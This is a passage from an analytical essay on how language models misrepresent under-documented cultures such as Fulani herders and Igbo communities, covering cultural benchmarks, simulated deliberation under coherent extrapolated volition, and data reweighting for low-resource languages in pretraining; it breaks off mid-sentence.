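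In his most surprising result, similarity to the originals fell from 0.730 to 0.468 for the Rajasthani epic when the prompt was in Hindi, from 0.616 to 0.504 for the Tamil poems, and from 0.665 to 0.393 for the Bengali tales. But the originals were English translations and the embedding model was trained mainly on English, so a flawless Bengali version of a tale might score just as badly. Rathore acknowledges this problem. Scoring a human Bengali translation of the originals with the same program would show how much of the drop comes from the measure itself.

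Embedding similarity is a poor measure of fidelity, even within English. It rises with shared topics and names, so a story that mentions Pabuji, his cattle and the region of Marwar can score well even if it gets the plot or moral wrong. It also can't capture what a performance adds, such as the scroll or the singer's adjustments to his audience. Rathore ran no significance tests on his small sample.

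Human judges give stronger evidence. According to Rathore's summary of *TALES* (Bhagat and colleagues, 2026), 108 native speakers from 71 Indian regions examined 540 generated stories and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of them. They found more errors for less-documented regions and languages. Yet when asked directly about the same cultural facts in English, the models answered correctly about 77% of the time, so they often failed to use facts they had learned in their stories.

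### Questions about Igbo culture

Igbo has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria, many of whom also read English. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., October 2026) presents 296 questions based on community sources and checked by native speakers. They cover kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One question is what it means when a kola nut, which hosts offer to guests, breaks into exactly five pieces.

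The researchers put each question to eight models in two forms, first with four possible answers and then as a request for an explanation of two to four sentences. They asked in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two. A native-speaking linguist scored the 1,415 explanations for a sample of 59 questions.

On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time. Some of the wrong options may be easy to reject without knowing anything about the Igbo. For example, one proverb teaches that people share first with the extended family and then within the household. A wrong option says it calls for equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which is an unlikely message for a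 proverb.

Some models did much worse on the multiple-choice questions when asked in Igbo, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from 99.0% to 46.1%. But for six of the eight models, the explanations were about as low in cultural accuracy in English as in the mixed prompts, so switching languages can't explain the failure. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 in Igbo. This suggests that Gemini had learned things from Igbo text that it didn't use when answering in English.

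Only one person scored the explanations, so it is unclear how much of the result reflects that person's strictness. Two of the four scores, accuracy and richness of detail, were identical on every response, so they count as only one piece of evidence. Apart from AfriqueQwen 14B, a fairly small model trained for African languages, none of the models is newer than OpenAI's GPT-OSS from August 2025, and today's leading models may explain much more. The study tests knowledge of customs, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about which customs a young Igbo woman would keep.

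Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other seven models' explanations. Its scores for language quality closely matched the linguist's, but its scores for cultural accuracy hardly matched at all and were far too high. This casts some doubt on *When AI Speaks*, which also used a language model as a judge, and on checking a simulated herder without asking a Fulani speaker.

### How much post-training contributes

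Some of the tilt in models' answers may come from post-training rather than the corpus. In post-training, raters compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that mostly Western raters will make the model favor Western assumptions. Santurkar and colleagues' income figures fit this account, since only the models that OpenAI had trained further gave answers closer to the views of richer Americans. The raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper were mostly young and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups whose views the models matched least.

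Durmus and colleagues, by contrast, varied the amount of training on human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. But their raters were mostly North American and their pretraining text was mostly English, so both influences pushed the model in a similar direction. Researchers could better separate these influences by post-training copies of one pretrained model with raters from different countries and giving every copy the same survey.

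The answer affects what a developer should do. Hiring different raters is much cheaper than collecting text from millions of people. But raters usually have to read the responses they judge, so a more international group could still consist entirely of literate people.

### Who the surveys leave out

The World Values Survey includes some people who are missing from the training text. Its interviewers mostly question people in person at home, so people who can't read can still take part. This makes it a better standard of comparison than data collected from online volunteers.

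The survey has gaps of its own. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, though *Measuring the Machine* (2026) puts its reach since 1981 at more than 120 countries with 94% of the world's population. The questionnaire is translated only into languages that are the first language of at least 15% of a country's people. Fulfulde falls well short of that in Nigeria, so the herder would probably have to answer in another language. The survey also samples adults in private households, so it can easily miss families who move with their cattle. The people it does reach answer a stranger alone, and they may answer differently in front of their relatives at a gathering like the Kpelle moot.

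*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) warns that small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers, which adds further uncertainty. The country comparisons seem more stable than individual answers. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options or changed the examples in the prompt, each model's country scores still correlated at 0.96 or higher with its original scores.

A bigger problem is that these comparisons use national averages. The Nigerian average includes both non-literate people and Lagos lawyers, so a model could match it while fitting the lawyers much better. None of the cross-national studies described here reports results by literacy. The only breakdown by education is for the United States, where Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models fitted well-educated people best. Nearly all American adults can read, so we can infer little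 from this about people who can't.

The World Values Survey records each respondent's schooling, so researchers could compare a model's fit to Nigerians who never went to school with its fit to Nigerian graduates. Without such a comparison, a low national score could mean that models misrepresent the values of people who don't write, or that they misrepresent those of everyone in the country, including people who post online.

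## What missing people do to a simulated deliberation

In a deliberation, a mistake about the herder spreads to the simulated people she talks with. In Arbital's description of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's extrapolated wishes disagree, such as the best pizza topping. Wrongly finding agreement is therefore worse than wrongly finding disagreement, because the AI then acts against people who would have objected instead of just failing to help.

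### Absent, filled in or stereotyped

A simulated deliberation may leave out a herder who writes little or nothing. It may infer her views from those of similar people who write more, such as her nephew in town. Or it may portray her as outsiders imagine people like her, for instance as a guardian of custom who distrusts anything new.

Suppose ten people discuss a plan to plough up a corridor along which cattle walk to their dry-season pasture. Six are farmers and four are herders. Support for the plan runs from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for). The farmers start at 70 and the herders at 10. In a simple version of a model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen (1990), people keep part of their first opinion and take the rest from the group:

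new opinion = a × starting opinion + (1 − a) × group average,

where a measures how firmly a person holds to her starting point. Let a be 0.5 for farmers and 0.8 for herders, who would lose their cattle along with the corridor. Repeating the rule until nobody moves gives the first row below. The other rows change only the herders.

| Herders in the discussion | Farmers' final support | Herders' final support |
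|---|---|---|
| Real herders (start at 10, a = 0.8) | 55 | 16 |
| None | 70 | – |
| Filled in from relatives in town (start at 50, a = 0.2) | 68 | 63 |
| Stereotyped (start at 10, a = 0.1) | 66 | 58 |

The real discussion ends in a split, with the farmers barely in favor, while all the others end with everyone in favor. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how differently the mistakes would look to an auditor.

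When no herders take part, the farmers hear nothing new and keep their original views, but an auditor can see from the list of participants that the herders are missing. When relatives in town supply the herders' opinions, the list looks complete, and the transcript appears to show four herders who listened and changed their minds.

The stereotyped herders start with the same opinion as real herders, so comparing their opinions with a survey would not reveal the error. The model has given them the wrong reason for it, loyalty to custom, so they drop their objection when the farmers offer to mark the old route with a monument. A stereotype could also err in the other direction by making the herders never give way, which would produce a deadlock over a plan that real herders might have accepted with a different route.

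### How readily simulated groups agree

These figures are based on the assumption that simulated people influence one another roughly as real people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this using 100 recorded human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao gave each participant's initial answer to an AI agent and had the agents discuss the task. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the agent discussions, or 95.6% when the model reasoned before answering.

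Agreement did not indicate that the agents were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" to keep the model from recognizing the textbook puzzle, the reasoning agents agreed on a wrong answer in 74.0% of groups. On the original puzzle, only 17.1% of the reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout. They also agreed in 91.0% of groups when they could not see one another's messages. Jang and colleagues' debates showed a similar pattern. Messages mattered much more without the reasoning step, when hiding them cut full agreement from 87.0% to 31.0%.

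About 20% of the human participants never posted anything, compared with 0.2% of the agents. A simulation in which nearly everyone speaks would leave out silences like the one that helped settle the Kpelle quarrel.

Unlike the Wason task, a quarrel over grazing has no correct answer. Shao also ran a small test on a question of values, using a discussion among 20 participants in a Japanese classroom about the ethics of AI in hiring. The agents changed their opinions less than the people did. Five groups are too few to settle anything, but this test is closer to the herders' case than the Wason task is.

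Other experiments also conflict on how readily simulated agents agree. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on a small Llama model held 362 debates without any instruction to agree. In most debates the agents ended with similar positions, and the longer the debate, the closer those positions were. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), seven models played a game in which members of a network try to agree although they have different incentives. The open models reached consensus less often than people do. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it when the agents were in tight clusters with few links between clusters and could not send messages. When a minority had the most connections, the open models, unlike human players, settled only on the majority's choice. In many villages the elders are such a minority, so a simulation might get the outcome wrong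 even if it modeled each villager's opinion correctly.

The direction of the error thus depends on the model and the task, so developers can't correct for it by discounting all simulated agreement by a fixed amount. Adding a few real herders to a mostly simulated assembly may not help either. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents described abstract shapes to each other. When agents made up a large share of the group, the people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shapes. The herders might likewise start arguing in the agents' terms, though people presumably hold firmer views about their cattle than about shapes.

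### A strong wish that the AI sees dimly

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He wrote that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. A shared wish counts for more as more people hold it and feel strongly about it, and for less as others oppose it. Muddle, or self-contradiction, also weakens a wish, as when a man would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. So does spread, or unpredictability, as when he has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

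He gave no formula, but a simple one shows how the rule could work:

weight = share of people × strength × clarity × predictability,

where the last three run from 0 to 1. Suppose 60% of a region's people mildly favor ploughing up the corridor (strength 0.2). They are muddled, because they also want the cheap milk that the herds provide (clarity 0.5). If the AI can predict them perfectly, their weight is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. The herders are 10% of the people, feel strongly (0.9) and don't contradict themselves. If the AI knows them equally well, their weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the corridor stays.

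The herders' result depends on the last factor. Yudkowsky's definition of spread includes outcomes that depend on facts that are "deterministic but unknown". Even if a herder knows exactly what she wants, her wish counts as having spread if the AI doesn't know it. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of p = 0.7 that the herders would object to the plan and 0.3 that they would welcome it just as strongly. If an objection counts as 1 and a welcome as −1, the average is 2p − 1, or 0.4. The AI's uncertainty alone cuts the herders' weight to 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036, and the farmers get their fields. The corridor is saved only if the AI is more than 83% sure that the herders would object.

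Thin data can also make a simulated person contradict herself. Suppose the AI's only sources on inheritance are an old man's testimony to a colonial court and an aid worker's interviews with young women. If it merges them into one typical herder, she will both defend and reject the same rule, even though each of the real people may have been clear about it.

A defender could reply that the AI doesn't need to predict individuals. Yudkowsky points out that it may be able to predict a whole population far more reliably than any one person, as pollsters can. Individual errors do average out if they are independent. But if the error for each person has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N people is

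σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N).

If the AI's errors about different herders are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging over a million simulated herders removes almost all the error. With ρ = 0.3, the typical error in the average never falls below about 55% of the error for a single person, however many the AI simulates. An AI that models a million herders from the same few dozen pages will tend to make the same mistake about all of them.

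### Safeguards in the same essay

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be slow to say yes and to listen carefully for a no. Spread and muddle should therefore weaken a demand for action much faster than they weaken a warning. In the example, a cautious AI might multiply the weight of the herders' objection by 0.7, the chance that it is real, and ignore the chance that they approve. The objection's weight would then be 0.063, just enough to stop the plough.

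This rule protects the status quo. If herders' wives want to change who inherits the cattle and most of their neighbors mildly oppose them, the AI would discount the women's wish because it knows little about them, but would carefully weigh the neighbors' objections. The rule also fails to protect people whose views the AI has filled in from someone else's, because the AI finds no objection from them to weigh.

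Spread and muddle both contribute to chaos, and how the AI measures chaos determines whether thin data on a tenth of the population would make it stop and call a programmer. If the herders' spread is 0.6 and everyone else's is zero, the population average is 0.06, which wouldn't trigger an alarm set at 0.2. An alarm that tested each affected group separately would go off. The essay doesn't specify which test to use.

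Later in the essay, Yudkowsky withdrew part of the coherence rule. He worried that too much compromise would make a flawed first procedure nearly impossible to replace. So he moved the rules about coherence and influence out of the initial procedure and treated them as features of a world that people might choose to live in. People who won strongly enough could then rewrite the whole procedure. For the herders, this would remove the penalty for spread, but also the power of a determined 10% to block the rest. He accepted that a united 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

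The later restatement on Arbital again lets a few people with strong preferences counterbalance many with weak ones. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament whose delegates can use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. If a simulation infers herders' preferences from their relatives in town, the simulated herders might use their influence on school fees rather than on defending the corridor.

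Another proposal on that page could remove a group's influence altogether. If the AI's builders, as extrapolated, would reject the first result, the AI tries again without the parts of anyone's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. An AI that knew a people mainly from officials' reports of cattle raids might judge them ruthless and exclude much of their decision-making from the second attempt.

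### Silencing and speaking for others

Arbital includes even uncontacted tribes in the extrapolation, partly because it seems unfair to ignore living people for being powerless. But philosophers who write about silencing have described how someone can be included in a procedure without being heard.

Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" in *Epistemic Injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black. The concept also applies to an interviewer who cuts a herder's account of the pasture from her two-page background because he thinks herders are superstitious. It may apply to what a model learns as well, since *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) warns that models memorize prejudices and can spread them at scale.

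Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits the simulated discussion less well. If simulated farmers doubt a simulated herder, they are doubting a model's guess, which may deserve doubt. A woman whom no crawler reached has not been disbelieved either. Fricker also discusses people whom nobody asks because of prejudice about what they could know. This would cover developers who thought of the herders and decided not to bother, but not a crawler that missed her nephew's page.

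Fricker's other concept, hermeneutical injustice, concerns gaps in the ideas a society shares. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, so she told the unemployment office that her reasons were personal, and it rejected her claim. The herders' case differs somewhat, because they often have the words and the outsiders lack them. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) comes closer to their situation by extending Fricker's idea to researchers who neglect a community's own concepts. Many Fulani speak of *pulaaku*, a code of conduct that prizes patience and reserve, though its content varies by region. A herder who is losing an argument in public may stop talking to keep her composure, and a model without the concept could easily record her silence as consent.

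Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) describes two ways an audience can silence a speaker. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognize the speaker as someone with knowledge. In testimonial smothering, the speaker leaves out what the audience seems unable to take in, because saying it would be risky. In one of Dotson's examples, Cassandra Byers Harvin told a white woman that she was researching how to raise black sons. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, and Harvin ended the conversation.

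Smothering limits the evidence that goes into a simulation. A tenant told a district officer only what she judged safe, and a model trained on his report will represent that as her whole opinion. The simulated tenant has no landlord to fear, and developers could instruct it to speak freely, but that would not recover what the real tenant kept to herself.

In *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak (1988) distinguishes between representing people by portraying them and representing them by acting as their proxy. A simulated herder in a deliberation does both. Developers can check the portrayal against real herders, but even a perfect portrayal would not give the simulation the authority to act for them, because they never appointed it.

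Spivak ends with Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young member of an armed independence group in Calcutta who killed herself in 1926 after failing to carry out an assassination. She had waited until she was menstruating, so that nobody would blame an illicit pregnancy. Her relatives still explained her death with the familiar story of a love affair, despite the evidence she had left against it.

None of this is a reason for developers to leave herders out. Spivak criticizes intellectuals who claim to step aside and let the oppressed speak for themselves, as though nothing stood in the way. Her argument also concerns people who have no way to be heard, and some herders do. Nigeria's cattle owners have a national association that lobbies politicians, though a hired herder or a herder's wife may have little say in it.

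### Could extrapolation remove the skew?

A defender of CEV can accept all of this about today's models and still expect the skew to disappear as the AI extrapolates, because of what people have in common. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favors and respecting property. In 961 of the 962 judgments they found, the cooperation was considered good. If the herder's considered wishes depend mostly on motives that everyone has, it hardly matters whose writing the AI used to learn about those motives.

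But shared motives are a poor basis for predicting what she would accept about a corridor. Farmers and herders both respect property, but they disagree about whether a path that cattle have used for a century belongs to anyone. The evidence for shared motives also comes from ethnographers, who may have found it easiest to notice morals like their own. Yudkowsky guessed that the wish to be a better person is universal but called his evidence worthless, adding that history books seldom contain interviews with the below-average half of humanity.

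The defender next argues that reflection shrinks the remaining differences. Learning and careful thinking would resolve many disagreements, because they rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. Yudkowsky adds that the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, while the goodwill of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King adds up because it includes everyone. Suppose the AI's first estimate of a herder's opinion is wrong by 30 points, and each step of reflection removes a fifth of the remaining error. After 20 steps the error is 30 × 0.8²⁰, about a third of a point, so a skewed starting point would hardly matter.

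This works only if the AI is right about how she reflects. If it learned from columnists how people change their minds, each step may also add a new error, say 2 points in the columnists' direction. The total error then settles at

2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 points,

no matter how accurate the first estimate was or how long the AI continues. Opinion surveys don't measure this second kind of error, because they record what people think and not what would change their minds. The condition that people should know more has a similar weakness. An AI can tell the simulated herder what agronomists have published, but it can't tell the simulated columnist which wells fail in a dry year if only the herders know.

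The defender's best argument is that a superintelligent AI could find out what it doesn't know. It could combine satellite images of cattle tracks, market prices, recorded songs and every ethnography. Yudkowsky suggests that even "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might predict some things correctly. If inference failed, the AI could learn Fulfulde and talk to the herders.

If two communities leave the same tracks, prices and songs but would settle an inheritance differently, the AI can only assign probabilities to what each would do, however intelligent it is. To find out, it has to ask them, and it will ask only if it sees a reason to. Suppose we count a wrong decision about the herders as a loss of 100 and asking them as a loss of 5. If the AI estimates a 30% chance that it has misjudged them, its expected loss from not asking is 30, so it asks. If it has guessed their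 views from those of their relatives and estimates only a 3% chance, its expected loss is 3, so it doesn't ask. A superintelligence with an accurate sense of its own ignorance would probably ask when it should, but Leike's assembly of language models, which developers could build much sooner, might well not.

### Correcting the evidence and overriding the answer

Some people fear the opposite mistake. An AI might correctly work out what humanity would want, and a reviewer at the company that built it might then judge the result too Western. If he changed it to fit his own idea of what non-Western people want, he would be overruling the herder while claiming to act on her behalf.

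Arbital treats this temptation as a general hazard. Its example is a group of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the result and recoil because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. But if nobody looks, a malfunction may go unnoticed. One compromise it considers is a single judge who sees the result and can answer only "proceed" or "stop", and so could block the result but not rewrite it.

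The worry is a strong argument against adjusting verdicts. A Western-looking answer isn't necessarily wrong, since Fulani women who learned more and thought it over might want the same inheritance rights as Swedish women. The worry is a weaker argument against collecting missing evidence before there is a verdict. If developers choose whom to interview by checking who is absent, and don't know how the interviews will affect the result, they have little opportunity to steer it. They could still favor some absent groups over others, so they would need to publish their rule for choosing.

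### Models in place of participants

Even an accurate simulation might be the wrong way to decide. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) reviews projects that use language models to summarize opinions, combine them, run discussions or stand in for voters by predicting their preferences. Some of these projects work well by their own measures. In a project on abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement the system matched them with captured their view excellently or exceptionally.

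Lazar and Manuali nevertheless argue that where people are unequal in power and deeply divided, models should not take over the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or replace fair and open procedures for settling conflicts. They would keep models out of formal decisions and use them to strengthen informal public debate. In the corridor, farmers and herders keep to a bargain partly because they made it themselves, will meet again next dry season and can reopen it if the rains fail. They would have none of these reasons to keep to a bargain made by simulations of them.

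A defender of CEV can answer that it is meant to govern only temporarily. Yudkowsky describes it as emergency first aid, and expects direct voting to take over as people's decisions come closer to what they would want on reflection. For the millions of small questions that Leike has in mind, the realistic alternative to simulating the herder is usually to ignore her. This is a good argument for simulation when a decision is minor and easy to reverse, but a poor one when the decision is about her land.

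Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard for people than for a superintelligence. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, people must accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Developers who use today's models to speak for herders are much closer to the politician than to the superintelligence. By that standard, they would have to tell the herders, in a language the herders speak, what the model predicts they want, and accept the answer if the herders say no.

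## Giving small languages more weight in training

Developers can't train a model on words that nobody wrote down, but they can change how much the existing material counts, which is called reweighting. In pretraining, this usually means sampling more text from small languages than their share of the corpus would give them. This raises those languages' weights in the training loss and lowers the weights of large ones.

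### Sampling by language

If a corpus contains an amount of text nᵢ in language i, the usual method draws the next piece of training text from that language with probability

qᵢ = nᵢᵃ ÷ (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + …),

where the exponent a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 1, each language gets its share of the corpus. With a = 0, every language gets the same share. Values in between shrink the differences without removing them.

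In Common Crawl's July release, English has about 8,800 times as many pages as Assamese, if Mint's figure is right. Lowering a has two effects:

| a | English pages drawn for each Assamese page | How much more often the model sees a given Assamese page than a given English one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,800 | the same |
| 0.7 | 580 | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 94 | 94 times |
| 0.3 | 15 | 580 times |
| 0 | 1 | 8,800 times |

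The gap between the languages narrows only because the model trains on the same Assamese pages repeatedly. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings for several well-known multilingual models, which correspond to a = 0.7 for Google's multilingual BERT, 0.5 for XLM, and 0.3 for XLM-R and mT5. Researchers still use 0.3 in 2026.

How often a model trains on a page also depends on the length of training. At a = 0.3, a model trains on each Assamese page about 580 times if it covers all the English text once, but only about 12 times if it covers a fiftieth of the English. Chung and colleagues calculate that with mT5's exponent and a trillion training tokens, a model would train on the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times.

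Extra weight also magnifies errors in labeling text by language. In the corpus used for mT5, only 40% of the documents labeled Marathi, a major Indian language, were well-formed Marathi, and 50% were in other languages. If a developer doubles the weight of such a collection, more than half of the extra training text is in the wrong language or isn't language at all.

### How soon repeated text stops helping

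Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to measure the value of rereading. One large model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes helped less and less. In their fitted formula, reading a text k times is worth about as much as reading

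1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(k − 1) ÷ 15))

different texts of the same size once. Four passes are worth 3.7 texts, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and 100 passes are worth 16, which is also the limit. Mint's share implies about 98,000 Assamese pages in the July release, so rereading could never make them worth more than about 1.6 million pages. English has nearly 870 million.

Later work suggests that this formula overestimates how much repetition helps the smallest languages. It predicts that loss levels off as text is repeated, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss of models with 300 million parameters began to rise after enough passes over 200 million tokens, because they were memorizing the text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen loss rise, and left most such runs out when fitting the formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found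 that the damage grows faster than the number of repeats, and that it is worse when a model is large relative to its supply of unique text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) compared collections of 200 million to 2 billion tokens and found that repetition stopped helping sooner with the smaller ones. Many languages have far fewer than 200 million tokens.

Most of these experiments repeated an entire training set, whereas a multilingual model trains on its few Assamese pages mixed with many others. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), from researchers at Apple, studied this case and found that a model can reuse scarce text 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with plentiful text, although the best number depends on the size of the model and of the scarce collection. That is more encouraging, but still far short of 580.

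### Capping the repeats

Chung and colleagues' UniMax method directly limits the number of passes over each language's text. The developer sets a total training budget and a maximum number of passes, N. Starting with the language that has the least text, the procedure allots each language an equal share of the remaining budget. If using that share would take more than N passes, the language gets exactly N passes and the rest of its share goes to the languages that follow.

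Suppose three languages have 1, 20 and 1,000 billion characters of text, the budget is 100 billion characters and N is 4. An equal share would be about 33 billion, but the smallest language is capped at 4 billion. The other two split the rest and get 48 billion each. With a = 0.3, the smallest language would get nearly 9 billion characters, or about 9 passes through its text, and the largest about 70 billion. The cap therefore helps the middle-sized language most and gives the smallest one less than it would get with a = 0.3.

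A model can do better in a language after training on less text in that language. Chung and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters with each method. At a = 0.3, the largest model began to memorize its Yoruba text, the smallest collection in the corpus, while a smaller model trained for the same time showed no obvious sign of this. On a question-answering test, UniMax beat a = 0.3 in Swahili despite training on less Swahili text. English scores were only about 1% better with sampling in proportion to the corpus, which gave English 47.7% of the training, than with UniMax, which gave it around 1%.

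Other developers have found this trade-off less attractive. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Lowering a from 0.7 to 0.3 improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.55 to 3.22 on the low-resource language tested, but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 on one of the large languages. UniMax gave 3.87 and 8.68, worse on both languages than either setting of a. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they decided not to give the small ones extra weight. Companies whose customers mostly use large languages have the same incentive.

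### What languages gain from one another

A small language can also benefit from text in other languages. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured this with more than 10,000 models in 252 languages. They trained each model on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of a target language, with or without text from ten others, and estimated how much target-language text alone would have given the same result. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text from other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the target language. The added text helped most when its languages were grammatically similar to the target language, and shared vocabulary made little further difference.

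Adding text in other languages made the models worse at large languages, in some cases by as much as removing over 85% of the text in those languages would have. Adding too much also began to hurt performance in small languages. Chang and colleagues attributed this to limited capacity, since all the languages in a model had to share at most 45 million parameters. Researchers call this drop in performance the curse of multilinguality.

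Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with much larger models in *ATLAS*, running 774 training experiments with up to 8 billion parameters. To find out whether one language helps another, they trained a model on equal parts of both and compared it with a model trained on the second language alone. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the remaining pairs among 38 languages. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. Pairs that shared a script did better on average than pairs that didn't, and sharing a script had a larger effect than sharing a language family. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

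These results suggest that the nephew's page would benefit more from training on other languages if he wrote Fulfulde in Latin letters rather than in Adlam, which no large language uses. Fulfulde's close relatives, such as Wolof and Serer, have little text that could help. Longpre and colleagues also found that how much one language helps a model learn another does not predict the reverse, so measuring how much Fulfulde text helps with French wouldn't show how much French text helps with Fulfulde.

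### Making room for more languages

Developers can partly relieve competition for capacity by spending more money. Longpre and colleagues estimate that serving four times as many languages without reducing performance in any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total. Each language needs 32% less text, because training on one language can improve performance in others, but training still takes 3.8 times as much computation. The estimate doesn't account for repeated text and assumes that every language can supply an equal share. Their curves for Hindi and Swahili, which have far more text than Fulfulde, already show diminishing returns from training on the same text repeatedly.

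Mixture-of-experts models can reduce the competition between languages. They store many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, which adds capacity with little extra computation. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 mixture-of-experts and ordinary models. When they increased the number of languages from 12 to 200, the loss on the original 12 rose by 0.0796 in the ordinary models but by only 0.0135 in models with 32 experts, 83% less.

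Averages can hide worse results for individual languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, using 1.92 times the compute returned the average loss on the original 50 to its earlier level, but 32 of them still had higher loss than before. Restoring all 50 took up to 2.32 times the compute. The 150 added languages had the most text of those remaining in FineWeb2, so the experiment provides little evidence about languages with only a few dozen pages.

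The curse of multilinguality may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a good multilingual representation, the capacity a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, though performance still falls in its experiments. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the curse to limited capacity and to mixtures that give too much weight to languages with poor text. The leading commercial models are much larger than any in these experiments, so competition for capacity is probably a smaller problem for them, but a larger model does not fix a shortage of good text.

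### Translated and synthetic text

If training repeatedly on the same pages stops helping, a developer can generate new ones by machine. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated a sample of 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, mostly European, and obtained about 4.8 trillion tokens. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, produced by a pipeline that translates text, checks it and repairs the worst of it. This material is labeled and its makers can trace it to its source, unlike the machine translations that a crawler picks up by accident.

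Training on translated text can raise a model's test scores considerably. Idahl and colleagues trained models with about 2 billion parameters on either translated or native web text in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations matched the others' final scores with 72% less text, and scored about 15% higher with the same amount. But the translations were made from English documents that had passed a strict quality filter, and the native text had not passed an equivalent one, so better source material may explain the whole gain. Many of the tests were also translated from English, which probably favored the models trained on translations.

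The evidence on fluency is mixed. An AI judge rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text, but human raters more often preferred the native-text models in five of six languages. The human raters made only 482 judgments in total, half of them for Swedish.

Results in India are harder to interpret. *BhashaKritika* (2025) compared training a 1-billion-parameter model further on synthetic text with training it again on the same web text. It concluded that synthetic text is a viable substitute. The scores were 0.512 and 0.509 on a test of choosing the more plausible of two sentences, and 0.500 and 0.499 on a test of recognizing paraphrases. Guessing would score about 0.5 on both tests, so neither can show which text is better.

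A few studies have measured how training on translated text affects cultural content. Idahl and colleagues tested Norwegian models on completing idioms and answering questions from the national broadcaster's quizzes. Models trained on native text did better than models trained on translations on both tests throughout training, in both written standards of Norwegian. The models trained on translations eventually did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests of common sense and general science. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, translated English into Indonesian and Tamil. Models that started on the translations and finished on native text often beat models trained only on native text, even when they used less native text. But tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as spotting abusive language, required more native text.

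None of these tests asked the models about values. There is nevertheless a general reason to expect translation to add nothing on that subject. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, written I, and a result called the data processing inequality implies that

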